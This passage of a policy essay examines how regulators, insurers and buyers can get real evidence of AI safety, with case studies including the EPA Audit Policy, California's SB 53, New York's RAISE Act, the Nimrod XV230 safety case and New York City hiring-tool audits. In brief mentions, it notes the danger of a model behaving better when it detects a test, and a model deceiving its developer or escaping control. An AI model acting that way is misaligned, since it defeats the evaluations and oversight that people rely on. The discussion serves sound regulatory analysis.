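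The condition matters because a safe harbour is worth most to the companies most likely to be sued. Suppose a good supplier expects lawsuits to cost it $500,000 on average, and a poor one, whose assistant fails ten times as often, expects them to cost $5 million. The table compares two safe harbours that each cost $300,000 to apply for and remove all this liability. The first requires only a written programme. The second requires the assistant to complete 3,000 test cases without a failure, and the table uses the probabilities of passing calculated earlier for the two assistants.

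| | Good supplier (fails 1 in 10,000) | Poor supplier (fails 1 in 1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost of lawsuits | $500,000 | $5 million |
| Gain from the written programme | $200,000 | $4.7 million |
| Chance of passing the test | 74% | 5% |
| Average gain from taking the test | $70,000 | −$50,000 |

Both suppliers would write the programme, and the poor one would gain far more from it. Only the good supplier would take the test, but at a price of $200,000 the poor supplier would take it too, even though it would still fail 19 times out of 20. A legislature that offers protection for a written programme may still get better programmes, but it should expect the riskiest companies to be the most eager to apply.

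### Insurance

Insurance moves the loss to a company that has been paid to take it. An insurer charges roughly the average loss it expects, plus its expenses, a profit and a margin for uncertainty. Under the warranty in the earlier example, the benefits agency's supplier would owe about $200,000 a year for a poor assistant and $20,000 for a good one. An insurer that could tell the two assistants apart would charge about $180,000 a year less to cover the good one.

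An insurer has a strong reason to read the evidence carefully, because it loses money if it misjudges the risk. If it cannot tell the two suppliers apart, it may charge both about $110,000, and the better one will probably go without cover. Insurance can also make a supplier less careful, because the insurer now pays for its mistakes. Insurers usually respond by making the customer pay the first part of each loss or raising the premium after a claim.

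An insurer can also use exclusions, clauses that list the losses it will not pay for. A policy that excluded any version the supplier had not tested would give the supplier a good reason to test. A policy that excludes all AI treats careful and careless suppliers alike, though having to bear their own losses also gives suppliers an incentive to take care if they have enough money to pay.

Insurance for AI systems is hard to price because insurers have few records of losses from AI. Suppose they had covered 200 AI systems for five years without a major loss. By the 3/n rule, those 1,000 system-years would show only that the annual chance of such a loss is probably below 0.3 percent. For a loss of $100 million, the fair annual premium per system, before expenses, could be anything from almost nothing to $300,000. Much of the record would also come from models that nobody uses any more.

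Losses from AI may also come all at once. An insurer with 200 customers, each with a 1 percent chance a year of losing $1 million, expects to pay $2 million a year. If the losses are independent, its yearly payouts will exceed $6 million less than once in 200 years. If all 200 customers use the same underlying model and it fails them together, the insurer still pays $2 million a year on average, but as a $200 million loss about once a century. It has to hold money against that year or pay another insurer to share the risk. Much of each customer's premium then reflects how many others use the same model, which the customer can't change by testing its own product.

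Rare disasters are harder still. If a developer has $200 million and a policy that pays up to $50 million, victims or the government will bear almost all the cost of a $10 billion disaster. Neither the developer nor the insurer has a financial reason to care about damage beyond what it could be made to pay, so the premium will be lower than the danger warrants.

Some insurers have moved to exclude AI from their policies, while others sell cover for it. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for many US insurers, prepared optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability policies, for use from January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion for policies that cover company directors and professional mistakes. Since 2018, Munich Re has sold cover for AI systems that perform worse than promised, and in 2025 the start-up Armilla began offering similar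 cover backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London. Another start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, combines insurance for AI agents with an audit against its own standard.

Sellers of AI insurance say they assess a system before insuring it. If they do, a lower premium would reward good evidence. But they also profit when customers believe that AI is dangerous enough to insure and that the seller's tests can measure the danger. A long record of insurance claims showing that systems with good test scores later caused fewer losses would be much better evidence for the tests than the sellers' own statements.

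### Reputation with customers

A developer with good evidence may sell more. *Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025) reports on interviews with 15 people who work on AI assurance, model evaluation, standards or training. It was a joint project of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, and the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American non-profit. Most interviewees expected the assurance profession to develop mainly because of regulation and market forces, but they were wary of relying on regulation while governments were deregulating.

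Groves and her colleagues cited evidence that demand for assurance by outsiders had lagged behind supply. One interviewee said assessors were finding much of their work in banking, healthcare and manufacturing, which are already closely regulated. Two others thought companies had too little reason to pay for assurance without regulation and liability. If they are right, some of the demand that looks like a market reward comes from the law.

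A large customer can still lead a supplier to produce evidence that other customers accept, which the contract bonus in the earlier example could not do. An interviewee from a multinational consulting firm described asking a small supplier to go through a certification process. The supplier found it very demanding, but afterwards it could also do business with many of the consulting firm's competitors.

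Other interviewees were more hopeful than their evidence justified. One said that audited AI performs better but gave no figures, and many of the 15 interviewees work in a business that would grow if customers believed that claim. Groves and colleagues acknowledged that their evidence was partial and that the interviewees might have conflicting incentives.

They offered two examples from the car industry. In 1959 an engineer at Volvo designed the three-point seat belt. Volvo ran crash tests to show that the belt protected people. The company also gave up its patent rights and built a reputation for safety. Other manufacturers adopted the belt, and governments later required it. Volkswagen advertised its diesel cars as clean, but in 2015 US regulators found that many of them contained software that reduced emissions only during official tests.

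Volvo's success is encouraging, but seat belts and crash tests are far easier to understand than evaluations of language models. British law also did not require drivers to wear belts until 1983, so a good reputation and a good product did not remove the need for a law. Volkswagen's customers rewarded false evidence for years. AI buyers face a similar danger if a model behaves better when it detects a test, even if the developer does not intend to cheat.

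Customers learn little from a badge that any company can get. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) gave members of one voluntary programme posters, press-release templates and other "green marketing support", whatever results they eventually achieved. In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, Toffel and Short (2008) reviewed earlier research and reported that most studies of such schemes found little connection between participation and measurable improvement. They argued that a signal is reliable only if it costs too much for bad companies to fake. Similarly, an interviewee in *Going pro?* said that some certificates for AI assessors imply real ability while others "just look nice", and that it is hard to know which are which.

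### Factories that reported themselves

Toffel and Short then studied a signal that did involve expense and risk. Under the EPA's Audit Policy, which began in 1995, a facility that looks for its own violations, reports them promptly, repairs the damage and prevents a recurrence can have its penalty reduced or waived. Pfaff and Sanchirico explained in *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004) that the reduction applies to the "gravity" part of the fine, not the "economic benefit" part. The facility has to pay for regular internal audits, and it takes a risk by telling a regulator that it has broken the law.

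This is a reputation with inspectors rather than customers. The EPA did not promise to inspect these facilities less often, and some of its staff took a confession as a sign that the facility was hiding something else.

Nearly 3,500 facilities reported violations between 1997 and 2003. Toffel and Short compared 688 of them with facilities that had not reported any but were in the same industry and had the same recent history of inspections, violations and enforcement. The full sample had 19,986 facilities. The researchers tracked each facility from two years before the disclosure to up to five years after it, and counted accidental and other one-off releases of toxic chemicals, such as those from a ruptured tank. About 5,600 facilities had the data needed for this analysis.

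After disclosing, facilities had 20 percent fewer of these releases than expected from the comparison group, or about 0.35 fewer a year. They had averaged 1.7 a year before disclosing. Inspections fell by 17 percent.

The improvement was concentrated among facilities with clean records in the year of disclosure and the two years before it. Their releases fell by 23 percent, and so did their inspections. At facilities with a recent violation or enforcement action, releases fell by only 7 percent, which could easily have been chance, and inspectors visited as often as before. The evidence that the two groups differed is weaker than the evidence that the clean facilities improved. If both groups had responded alike, a gap in releases this large would still appear about 6 percent of the time. Toffel and Short (2011), the journal version of *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, again found that disclosers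 improved on average and that regulators shifted their attention elsewhere.

The comparison was careful, but the facilities chose whether to disclose. A new manager who cared about safety might have reported the old violations and replaced the old tanks in the same year, even without the EPA's offer. Toffel and Short found that releases had followed similar trends in both groups before the disclosures, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out. Facilities also reported their own releases. Some may have reported fewer releases when the actual number hadn't fallen, although better audits could equally have led them to notice and report more.

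Pfaff and Sanchirico found that the typical disclosed violation was fairly minor. *Corporate Self-Policing and the Environment* compared 551 companies that used the policy with 551 that had been caught breaking environmental law in other ways. Large companies were more likely to use the policy, and they tended to disclose failures to file reports rather than serious emissions. A minor disclosure can still accompany a real improvement, but regulators shouldn't measure success by the number of disclosures.

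The study suggests that an AI regulator could reasonably offer lower penalties to developers who look for and report their own failures, but should check a developer's record before relaxing its scrutiny. Toffel and Short suggested admitting only companies that qualify in advance. The US workplace safety agency does this, exempting companies from routine inspections if they have both a comprehensive safety programme and low injury rates. An AI regulator could similarly ask for a low rate of confirmed failures as well as a good testing process.

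The study cannot show that the same offer would work on AI developers. A chemical plant may run the same equipment for decades, but an AI company may replace its model within a year, so its past record is weaker evidence about its next product. The study's method also could not detect a change in the risk of a catastrophe, because it relied on toxic releases that the plants had more than once a year and had to report. Finally, the Audit Policy depended on laws that already limited pollution and on inspectors who might have found the violations anyway, because a regulator cannot offer to reduce a penalty when no rule has been broken.

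## How much freedom should engineering leaders have over their process?

Even rewards such as the EPA's depend on rules, so governments and buyers have to decide how detailed to make those rules. Each detail takes a decision away from engineering leaders, who choose a team's tools, plan the order of its work and decide how to use its limited testing time. These leaders usually know their product better than any regulator does, but they are also under pressure to release it.

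### What a detailed rule takes away

The Pentagon has traditionally bought software much as it buys ships. Its officials write a specification and a list of tasks, then hold the contractor to both. The National Academies committee found that the requirements were almost inevitably imprecise and that users' needs had changed by the time the software arrived. Officials could fix either problem only by renegotiating the contract, which added cost and delay.

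A team that controls the order of its work can show users an early version and put off design decisions until it knows more. Companies that run online services may release hundreds of updates a day, trying each on a small share of customers and withdrawing it if something goes wrong. They couldn't work this way if a rule required an approved design before anyone wrote code, or demanded a full round of tests at fixed milestones. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2024 that milestone-based testing was hindering the Pentagon's software acquisition pathway.

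Detailed standards can also push engineers into a bad design. The committee cited an example from Jennifer Pahlka's *Recoding America* (2023). A contractor working on the ground system for GPS satellites read a standard government architecture as calling for an Enterprise Service Bus, a central layer through which programs exchange messages. Trying to include one seriously damaged the project. The contractor had misapplied the standard, but contractors have good reason to read standards this literally, because if a project fails, a contractor that followed the standard can defend itself more easily than one that departed from it.

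Engineers welcome some strict rules. If a project fixes how its parts exchange data, each team can build its own part however it likes and still expect it to fit. The committee recommended this kind of architecture because it lets teams work quickly without waiting for one another.

### When a better tool replaces a required test

A detailed rule does the most obvious harm when engineers find something better than the required practice. Microsoft's SDL, for example, required static analysis and fuzzing, which can catch memory flaws. In a memory-safe language such as Rust, the compiler rejects many programs that could contain such flaws, and runtime checks block the rest. The National Academies committee observed that these languages can limit or remove the need for static analysis and fuzzing in some cases. Components that engineers have proved correct can also make many of the usual checks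 unnecessary.

Somebody has to judge which cases those are. Rust lets programmers mark sections of code as "unsafe" and call older code written in C, and memory flaws can enter through either. Rust also doesn't stop a program from showing one claimant another's medical file. Before dropping a scan for memory flaws, a leader should confirm that the program avoids unsafe sections, which is often easy to check, and keep the tests for other mistakes. A rule that requires the scan for all code prevents leaders from making this judgement. It also makes Rust less attractive, because the team has to switch languages and still run the old scan.

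The waste matters most when testing time is scarce. Suppose the supplier of the benefits assistant has 20 weeks of testing time for each release, and a rule requires five weeks of fuzzing for each conventional component.

| Component | Weeks of testing under the rule | Serious flaws found per week |
|---|---|---|
| Old program that reads scanned letters, in C | 5 | 2 |
| New web service, in Rust | 5 | 0.1 |
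| Language model | 10 | 1 |

If the leader could move the five weeks from the web service to the language model, the team would find five more flaws in the model and, on average, half a flaw fewer in the service, for a net gain of 4.5 flaws. The real gain would be somewhat smaller, since each extra week usually finds fewer flaws than the last.

But a leader in a hurry might use the five weeks to release the product sooner, and the team would then miss half a flaw without finding any others in exchange. On these figures, letting leaders move the time is still worthwhile if more than one in ten would spend it on the model. If the regulator dropped the fuzzing requirement, a hurried leader could also skip fuzzing the old letter reader and miss 10.5 flaws, so at least seven in ten leaders would have to use their freedom well for the change to break even. It is therefore much safer for a regulator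 to let developers replace a required test than to let them omit one.

A rule can require a practice but allow developers to replace it with another that they show is at least as good. Google's scheme for faster security reviews worked similarly, since a team could write its own access code if it accepted a longer review.

### Requiring firms to manage risk, but not how

Management-based regulation gives engineering leaders more freedom. A firm must identify its risks, write procedures to control them, follow the procedures, check whether they work and revise them. The regulator can inspect the plan and the records, but the firm chooses the methods. A social media company, for example, would have to look for ways its recommendations could harm teenagers' mental health and set up a way to notice that harm, such as a channel for user complaints.

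Coglianese and Crum favour this approach for AI because, to write a fixed rule, a regulator needs a fairly stable group of products that fail in similar ways for reasons it understands. A program that looks for tumours, a chatbot and a driverless car have little in common, and each may change within months. A simple rule can also fail to prevent the harm it was written for. If a regulator bans developers from using data on race, a model may still discriminate by learning from postal codes, and the ban may stop the developer from checking for this.

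Coglianese and Crum also discuss a 2018 crash in Arizona, in which a self-driving test car killed a woman crossing a dark road. The system detected her 5.6 seconds before the collision but never correctly identified her. They suggest that an outside reviewer of the company's safety plan might have asked for more tests at night. That may be true, but a fixed rule requiring night tests would have done the same, so the example supports planning ahead more than it supports flexibility.

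Coglianese and Crum accept that a few exact rules make sense, such as requiring a chatbot to give crisis line details when somebody asks how to harm themselves. They also acknowledge that management-based regulation can fail. The regulator has to decide which systems need a plan, what the plan must cover and how closely people must supervise the AI. Firms may "go through the motions", so somebody has to audit them. For a type of system with a bad record, the regulator might demand more frequent monitoring or insist on approving the plan.

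The audit is harder than they suggest. They prefer management-based regulation partly because regulators know less about AI than developers do. But an inspector who knows too little to write a good rule may also struggle to recognise a bad plan.

In *Management-Based Regulation* (2003), Cary Coglianese and David Lazer explain when this approach is worth the effort. If firms are much alike, a government can tell them all what to do. If it can easily measure the result, it can set a target and let firms choose how to reach it. Management-based regulation suits cases where firms differ too much for a common practice and the outcome is hard to measure. It also works better where a firm's interests overlap with the public's, because the firm then has a reason to act on what it learns from planning.

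By this test, the benefits agency doesn't need management-based regulation for its main concern, wrongful closures, because it can measure them and set a limit of one in 1,000. Management-based regulation fits the rare disasters that worry people about the most capable general-purpose models, since nobody can count those in advance and developers' models and safeguards differ. Interests overlap less there, because a developer would suffer from a disaster but, as with insurance, would bear only part of the loss.

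### Thirty-one thousand factories

The best evidence on management-based regulation comes from outside AI. In the 1990s, laws in 14 US states required factories to study their use of toxic chemicals and plan how to prevent pollution, but let the factories choose what to change. The economist Lori Bennear's *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (2007) uses data from about 31,000 manufacturing plants to compare those covered by these laws with those in other states, before and after the laws took effect.

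Reported toxic releases fell by roughly 30 percent at the covered plants relative to the others. The covered plants were also more likely to change their production to create less pollution. The benefit lasted about six years after a state adopted its law, and Bennear found no clear effect after that. Plants may have made the cheap improvements first and then run out. Managers may also have started copying the old plan whenever a new one was due.

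The plants supplied the figures themselves, and many were estimates. A plant had to report a chemical only if it handled more than a set amount in a year. If the threshold was 10,000 pounds, a plant that reduced its use from 10,100 to 9,900 could stop reporting, and its releases would appear to fall to zero. Reported releases could also rise when actual releases had not, because a plant that studied its chemicals carefully might find releases it had missed. And in a total measured in pounds, a mildly toxic chemical counted as much as a very dangerous one.

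Even so, 30 percent is a large effect for laws that did not specify which equipment to buy. Coglianese and Crum also cite a study that found fewer illnesses after US regulators required juice makers to plan for food hazards. AI developers may respond less strongly, because preventing harm to strangers may not save them money the way wasting less solvent does for a factory. Over six years, an AI developer's plan would also have to stay useful through many new models, so a regulator should expect the decline to start sooner unless it keeps asking for new evidence.

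### Developers that write their own rules

California, New York and the EU have applied a version of this approach to developers of the most capable models. Each relies on safety frameworks that the developers write themselves.

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, it requires large developers to publish a framework and transparency reports, sets up a system for reporting critical safety incidents, and protects whistleblowers. The framework must cover models a company uses only internally as well as those it sells. The state can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework. However, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation.

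*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes the law as trusting companies to design their own risk management while public bodies verify their claims. California still has to decide how detailed the frameworks must be, which will largely determine how much freedom developers have. Singer and colleagues also want the state to get better at evaluating models and to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

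New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the codified text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026). Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* explains that the legislature repealed an earlier version from 2025, and that the Act's requirement to publish a framework now has the same wording as California's law. The Act defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*.

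Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports that New York's RAISE Act covers companies with annual revenue above $500 million. They must register with the state by the day the Act takes effect and report safety incidents within 72 hours. A first violation can cost up to $1 million and later ones up to $3 million. The state opened its registration portal in November, and the attorney general announced a unit to enforce the Act a week later, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). A similar law in Illinois also starts in 2027.

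The EU's AI Act imposes binding obligations on providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks, and a provider can demonstrate compliance by signing the EU's voluntary code of practice. Stelling and colleagues wrote in 2025 that a signatory must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets specified criteria for risk management. The obligations have applied since August 2025, and the Act's original timetable let the European Commission begin enforcing them in August 2026. The EU has postponed the Act's separate obligations for high-risk systems.

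The American laws leave developers free to choose their safety methods but specify what they must disclose. New York's definition of a critical safety incident, for example, includes a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially increases the risk of catastrophe. An engineering leader can choose how to test for deception but must disclose a serious case. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can.

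Fining a company for breaking its own framework makes precise commitments legally riskier than vague ones. A developer that promises to stop training whenever a model passes a certain test for dangerous skills can be fined for carrying on, while one that promises only to "consider" stopping runs little risk of a fine. The state therefore has to set a minimum level of detail, or it will discourage precise commitments. The fines are also small. A $1 million penalty is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company that New York covers, and a far smaller share for the leading developers.

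These arrangements may not last. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports that California legislators introduced further bills in December 2026, some of which would create independent oversight of frontier developers. A draft federal bill, which nobody had formally introduced, would for three years override state laws on AI model development.

### What developers promised when they could choose

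The frameworks show what leading companies commit to when they write the rules. In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI graded the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. For each of the 780 pairs of company and criterion, they gave a score, quoted the relevant passages, explained their reasoning and suggested an improvement.

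Anthropic scored highest, with 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, with 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company would score 54 percent if it matched the best of the 12 companies on each criterion.

| Part of the framework | Median score | Score from matching the best on every criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Governance: who decides, and who checks them | 20% | 75% |
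| Treatment: safeguards against known risks | 21% | 54% |
| Identification: finding possible dangers | 16% | 47% |
| Analysis: measuring risk and deciding how much is too much | 17% | 39% |

Most companies scored near zero on looking for unknown risks. They focused on a few familiar categories, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. No company scored above 25 percent for defining how much risk it would tolerate, because the companies used words like "severe" and "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. Their plans for preventing a loss of control over a model mostly described research they hoped to do.

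The frameworks also left big decisions open. Most companies wrote that they "may consider" serious steps such as pausing development, and did not make clear who had the final say. Seven of the 12 scored zero for involving internal auditors. Some companies weakened their commitments in later versions without a clear justification. They did not publish a record of the changes with reasons, so outsiders could not easily tell whether a company had revised its commitments sensibly or backed away from them.

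Stelling and colleagues acknowledged that scoring involves judgement, that they assessed whether a commitment was present rather than how good it was, and that companies may do more or less than they write down. A low score therefore doesn't show that a company's models are dangerous. Scores also depend on the criteria, which follow a proposal led by Siméon Campos, one of the graders. A young industry would naturally score badly against practices that airlines and nuclear plants developed over decades.

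The comparison between companies avoids most of that last problem. A company that scores 18 percent could triple its score by copying commitments its competitors have already published. So a lack of known practices can't explain all the low scores, at least in governance, where the gap is widest. In risk analysis, even combining the companies' best commitments yields only 39 percent, which suggests that nobody yet knows how to do it well. A regulator therefore has good grounds for setting exact rules about governance, but much weaker grounds for dictating how developers measure risk.

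### The case for exact rules

Freedom over process can be expensive, especially for small companies. A ten-person company may prefer a law that lists the tests it must run, because it can buy those tests. To design its own risk process, it has to hire somebody who knows how. If the design costs $100,000, that is $10,000 per employee at the small company and $10 per employee at a company of 10,000. Defence software teams without a common framework had a similar burden.

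A government can spare small firms this expense by publishing a ready-made process and accepting it as compliance, while letting any firm use a different process if it can justify the choice. The SSDF could serve this purpose for ordinary software, because its practices are general enough for many kinds of product. The objection has little force against New York's law, which leaves out companies with revenue below $500 million. It matters more for the AI Act's high-risk duties, which also apply to small suppliers.

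A harder objection is that management-based regulation works only for firms that are able and willing to control their risks. The largest AI developers are able if any firm is, but they may not be willing. Toffel and Short's study found improvement mainly at factories with clean records, which suggests that regulation relying on a firm's good faith may be least effective for the firms that pose the most danger.

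Competition can make even a well-meaning leader skimp on testing. Suppose two rival developers are each deciding whether to spend an extra month on tests. The tests would save a developer $10 million in later lawsuits and repairs, but a developer that tests alone would lose $30 million in sales to its rival, which releases first. If both test, each gains $10 million. If only one tests, it ends up $20 million worse off and its rival gains $30 million. Each does better by skipping the tests whatever the other does, so both skip them and neither gains anything.

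Some frameworks make this problem worse. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure their risk relative to their competitors'. If one developer lowers its standards, the others can lower theirs without breaking any promise. Publishing the frameworks helps outsiders notice the decline but doesn't remove the reason for it.

In the example, requiring both developers to test for a month would leave each $10 million better off. The rule wouldn't have to specify which tests to run. Competition is a strong reason to require testing, but a weak reason to have a regulator choose the methods. Developers could too easily satisfy a rule about time alone with undemanding tests, so they should also have to show what their tests could have detected and what they found.

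Many of the exact rules that would improve the frameworks would not reduce engineering leaders' freedom. A government could require each large developer to appoint a senior risk officer, involve internal auditors, name the person who can stop a release, and publish a reason whenever it weakens a commitment. Anthropic's framework already described in detail a role much like the risk officer's. These rules constrain executives and may give an engineering leader more freedom to insist on another month of testing when the sales department objects.

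Exact technical rules are harder to justify, but some are worth having, such as a requirement to use memory-safe languages for new conventional code, with exceptions for teams that can show another method works as well. Where developers are still working out the right practice, such as how to measure the risk of losing control of a model, the regulator should require each developer to state how much risk it will accept and defend how it measures that risk. Bennear's findings are a reason to review both kinds of rule regularly.

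## When does paperwork take the place of assurance?

Regulators that let developers choose their own methods, and buyers who ask for an assurance case, have to judge developers largely by their documents. Paperwork takes the place of assurance when people rely on such a document without anyone having checked whether it describes the real system. One of the clearest examples, a British military aircraft with an approved safety case, comes from outside AI.

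### The loss of Nimrod XV230

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft, refuelled in mid-air over Afghanistan. Within 90 seconds the crew had a fire warning from the bomb bay and a smoke warning from another bay. The pilots turned towards Kandahar airfield. Six minutes after the first warning, a Harrier jet pilot saw the Nimrod explode at about 3,000 feet (Haddon-Cave, 2013, *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*). All 14 people on board died.

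The defence secretary asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, to investigate the 2006 crash. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), he concluded that fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling and collected in a compartment beside a fuel tank, where a pipe carrying very hot air set it alight. The crew could not reach the compartment. Engineers had created the danger in stages, fitting the pipe in about 1969, connecting an extra air-conditioning system to it about ten years later, and installing permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989.

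According to *MASSC Issue 3*, the British military aviation regulator's manual on safety cases, there is at least an even chance that no part of the aircraft failed. The valve that released the fuel and the pipe that lit it may both have worked as designed. A mechanic inspecting each part would then have found nothing wrong, because the danger came from how close together the parts were. A safety case is supposed to catch this kind of danger because it has to cover the whole aircraft.

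British regulations had required safety cases for military aircraft since September 2002. The Nimrod's took from 2001 to 2005 and cost several hundred thousand pounds. BAE Systems, the successor to the firms that designed the aircraft, carried out the first two phases, and the defence ministry's Nimrod team carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser. The regulator's manual lists several errors in the result:

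| Entry in the safety case | The actual aircraft |
|---|---|
| A fire detection and suppression system protects the compartment. | The compartment had neither. |
| The hot-air pipe is in use only while the engines start. | Crews routinely used it throughout the flight. |
| Insulation keeps the surface of the pipe cooler than the air inside. | The insulation had gaps, and some parts of the pipe had none. |
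| A fuel coupling leaks about once in a million flying hours. | The fleet had about 30 such leaks in 1988, and one a fortnight by 2006. |

The safety case also missed the risk that fuel from the valve could run back along the outside of the fuselage and seep in through the joints, although this had happened before. In the Review's summary, reposted as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, Haddon-Cave called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". He concluded that proper care would have revealed the fire risks and prevented the loss.

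The regulations had required evidence and argument about the aircraft itself, so choosing that approach over a process mandate is not enough to prevent empty paperwork. Process mandates can fail in the same way. *Normalisation of deviance*, in the London Review of Books, compared the Nimrod's safety case with the food safety plan of a butcher whose mishandled meat caused an outbreak of illness. Such a plan has to identify the points where food could become unsafe and explain how the business controls them. Inspectors did not notice that the butcher's plan included impossibly fast cooling times and left out the bought-in products that caused the outbreak.

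### How a document replaces the work

Documents are much easier to check than systems. A reviewer at a desk can confirm that a safety case has a page about fire, but somebody has to open up the aircraft to see whether the compartment has an extinguisher. A former railway inspector told Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash that audits "tended to chase paper trails" and that auditors seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate, according to Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*. If reviewers judge the document, its writers have a reason to put their effort into it. Haddon-Cave found that consultants often padded military safety cases to justify their invoices and give the report a "thud factor".

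The people who write a safety case may also know too little about the system. Nobody at RAF Kinloss, the Nimrods' home base, helped to write the Nimrod safety case, and very few people there knew it existed. The full version was available on only one computer terminal, at a BAE Systems site. A mechanic could have corrected the leak rate, and a crew member could have pointed out that the hot pipe ran throughout the flight, but nobody asked them. With AI, a compliance officer might similarly write, based on the design, that a caseworker reviews every claim the benefits assistant marks for closure, when in practice busy caseworkers approve the closures 50 at a time.

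Reviewers often lack the time or skill to notice that work is unfinished. BAE Systems left 40 percent of the hazards "open" and 30 percent "unclassified", and the fire hazard from the hot pipe, number H73, was both. The company deliberately concealed the scale of the unfinished work at the handover meetings, but a careful reader of its reports could have found it. The ministry's team had put a fairly junior person in charge and did not read the reports carefully. QinetiQ approved the work without reading any of them. The ministry's team later classed H73 as "tolerable".

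These reviewers worked in an organisation that was trying to cut its costs by 20 percent in five years. A former senior officer told Haddon-Cave that people had once needed to focus on airworthiness to get ahead, but that by 2004 they needed to focus on their budgets. Even with more time, the reviewers would also have needed the right skills. Tim Kelly, a safety engineer at the University of York, pointed out that challenging a safety case takes different skills from writing one, and that organisations often overlook this.

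People writing a safety case may also start from the conclusion that the system is safe. Those involved with the Nimrod widely assumed it was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as a record of what they already knew. That history was weaker evidence than it seemed, because the aircraft did not have its permanent refuelling equipment for most of that time and the RAF had used the fleet more heavily since the late 1990s. In November 2004, while work on the safety case was still under way, a hot-air pipe ruptured in another Nimrod. Anyone trying to find out whether the aircraft was safe should have treated the rupture as important evidence.

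Finally, a safety case may come too late to affect the design. By 2001 the Nimrod's design was decades old, and correcting a serious flaw would have meant changing aircraft that the RAF was using in Afghanistan and elsewhere. Kelly described the "apologetic safety case", an argument that something is acceptable even though it doesn't quite work as intended. An AI company that writes its safety case after announcing a release date will be tempted to write one.

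Auditors cannot add assurance at the end of development. An auditor can discover that engineers never separated an online shop's billing code from its advertising code, but the engineers would still have to separate it. The National Academies committee observed that mathematical proof works best when engineers design the software with proofs in mind, and is hard to apply to older code. If developers do not plan for evidence early, some of it may be too expensive to obtain later.

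Kelly and his York colleague John McDermid advised engineers to look for hazards in an existing system as people now use it, and to decide which to deal with first. They advised against trying to reconstruct the safety case that somebody should have written at the start.

### The dispute over safety cases

Some engineers blame the method itself. Nancy Leveson of MIT argues that people who have to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and give too little weight to evidence that it isn't. She would rather have engineers look for ways the system could cause harm. Haddon-Cave similarly called many military safety cases self-fulfilling prophecies. He also distrusted the diagrams, some of them yards long, that engineers use to connect claims with evidence, because complexity can be falsely comforting. Ramakrishna, Hartsell and colleagues (2020), in *A Methodology for Automating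 Assurance Case Generation*, likewise noted that the most widely used notation had made arguments easier to express but no better.

Yet Haddon-Cave called safety cases "invaluable" when people use them properly, and advised the ministry to keep them. He wanted them to be short and easy to understand, with crews and mechanics playing a major part in writing them, and renamed "risk cases" so that the people writing them would think about managing risk instead of assuming safety. Kelly and McDermid suggested arguing that "the risks are controlled", not that the system is safe, and listing what still needs fixing. To counter the bias, Bloomfield and Rushby propose the search for defeaters described earlier and a separate team that argues the opposite case.

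Leveson is right about the bias, but looking for hazards would not have been enough to save XV230. The fire hazard from the pipe was already listed as H73, and nobody assessed it properly. A hazard analysis, like a safety case, is a document that people can leave unfinished or approve unread. Defenders of safety cases have to explain why investigators found the same faults in the railways and across the armed forces. If safety cases help only when people write and review them well, their value depends on how often that happens, and neither side has good figures.

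### New York's audits of hiring tools

One example from AI regulation is a New York City law, in effect since July 2023, that prohibits employers from using certain automated tools for hiring and promotion without a bias audit and notices to the people affected (NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, *Automated Employment Decision Tools*, 2023). Each year an independent auditor must compare how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races, and the employer must publish the results. If a tool selects 50 percent of men and 35 percent of women, the "impact ratio" for women is 35 divided by 50, or 0.7. The law sets no minimum ratio, though under a rule of thumb from federal discrimination law, a ratio below 0.8 calls for further investigation.

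For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 Cornell University students searched for information from 391 employers in the autumn of 2023, spending up to half an hour on each. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices from 13. Only 11 employers had published both.

The researchers could not tell how many of the other employers were breaking the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. One employer may therefore need an audit while another using the same tool does not. Each employer decides for itself whether the law applies, and outsiders have no formal way to challenge that decision. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Some employers may also have sent notices only to applicants, and the students did not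 apply.

The published results looked good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. But auditors said in interviews for a companion study that many tools on the market fall below that level. Several said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. That may have been in the clients' interest, because the fine is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 for a year, and evidence of bias could cost a company much more in a discrimination lawsuit. Employers with the worst results therefore have the strongest reason to hide them, and the published audits probably make hiring tools look fairer than they are.

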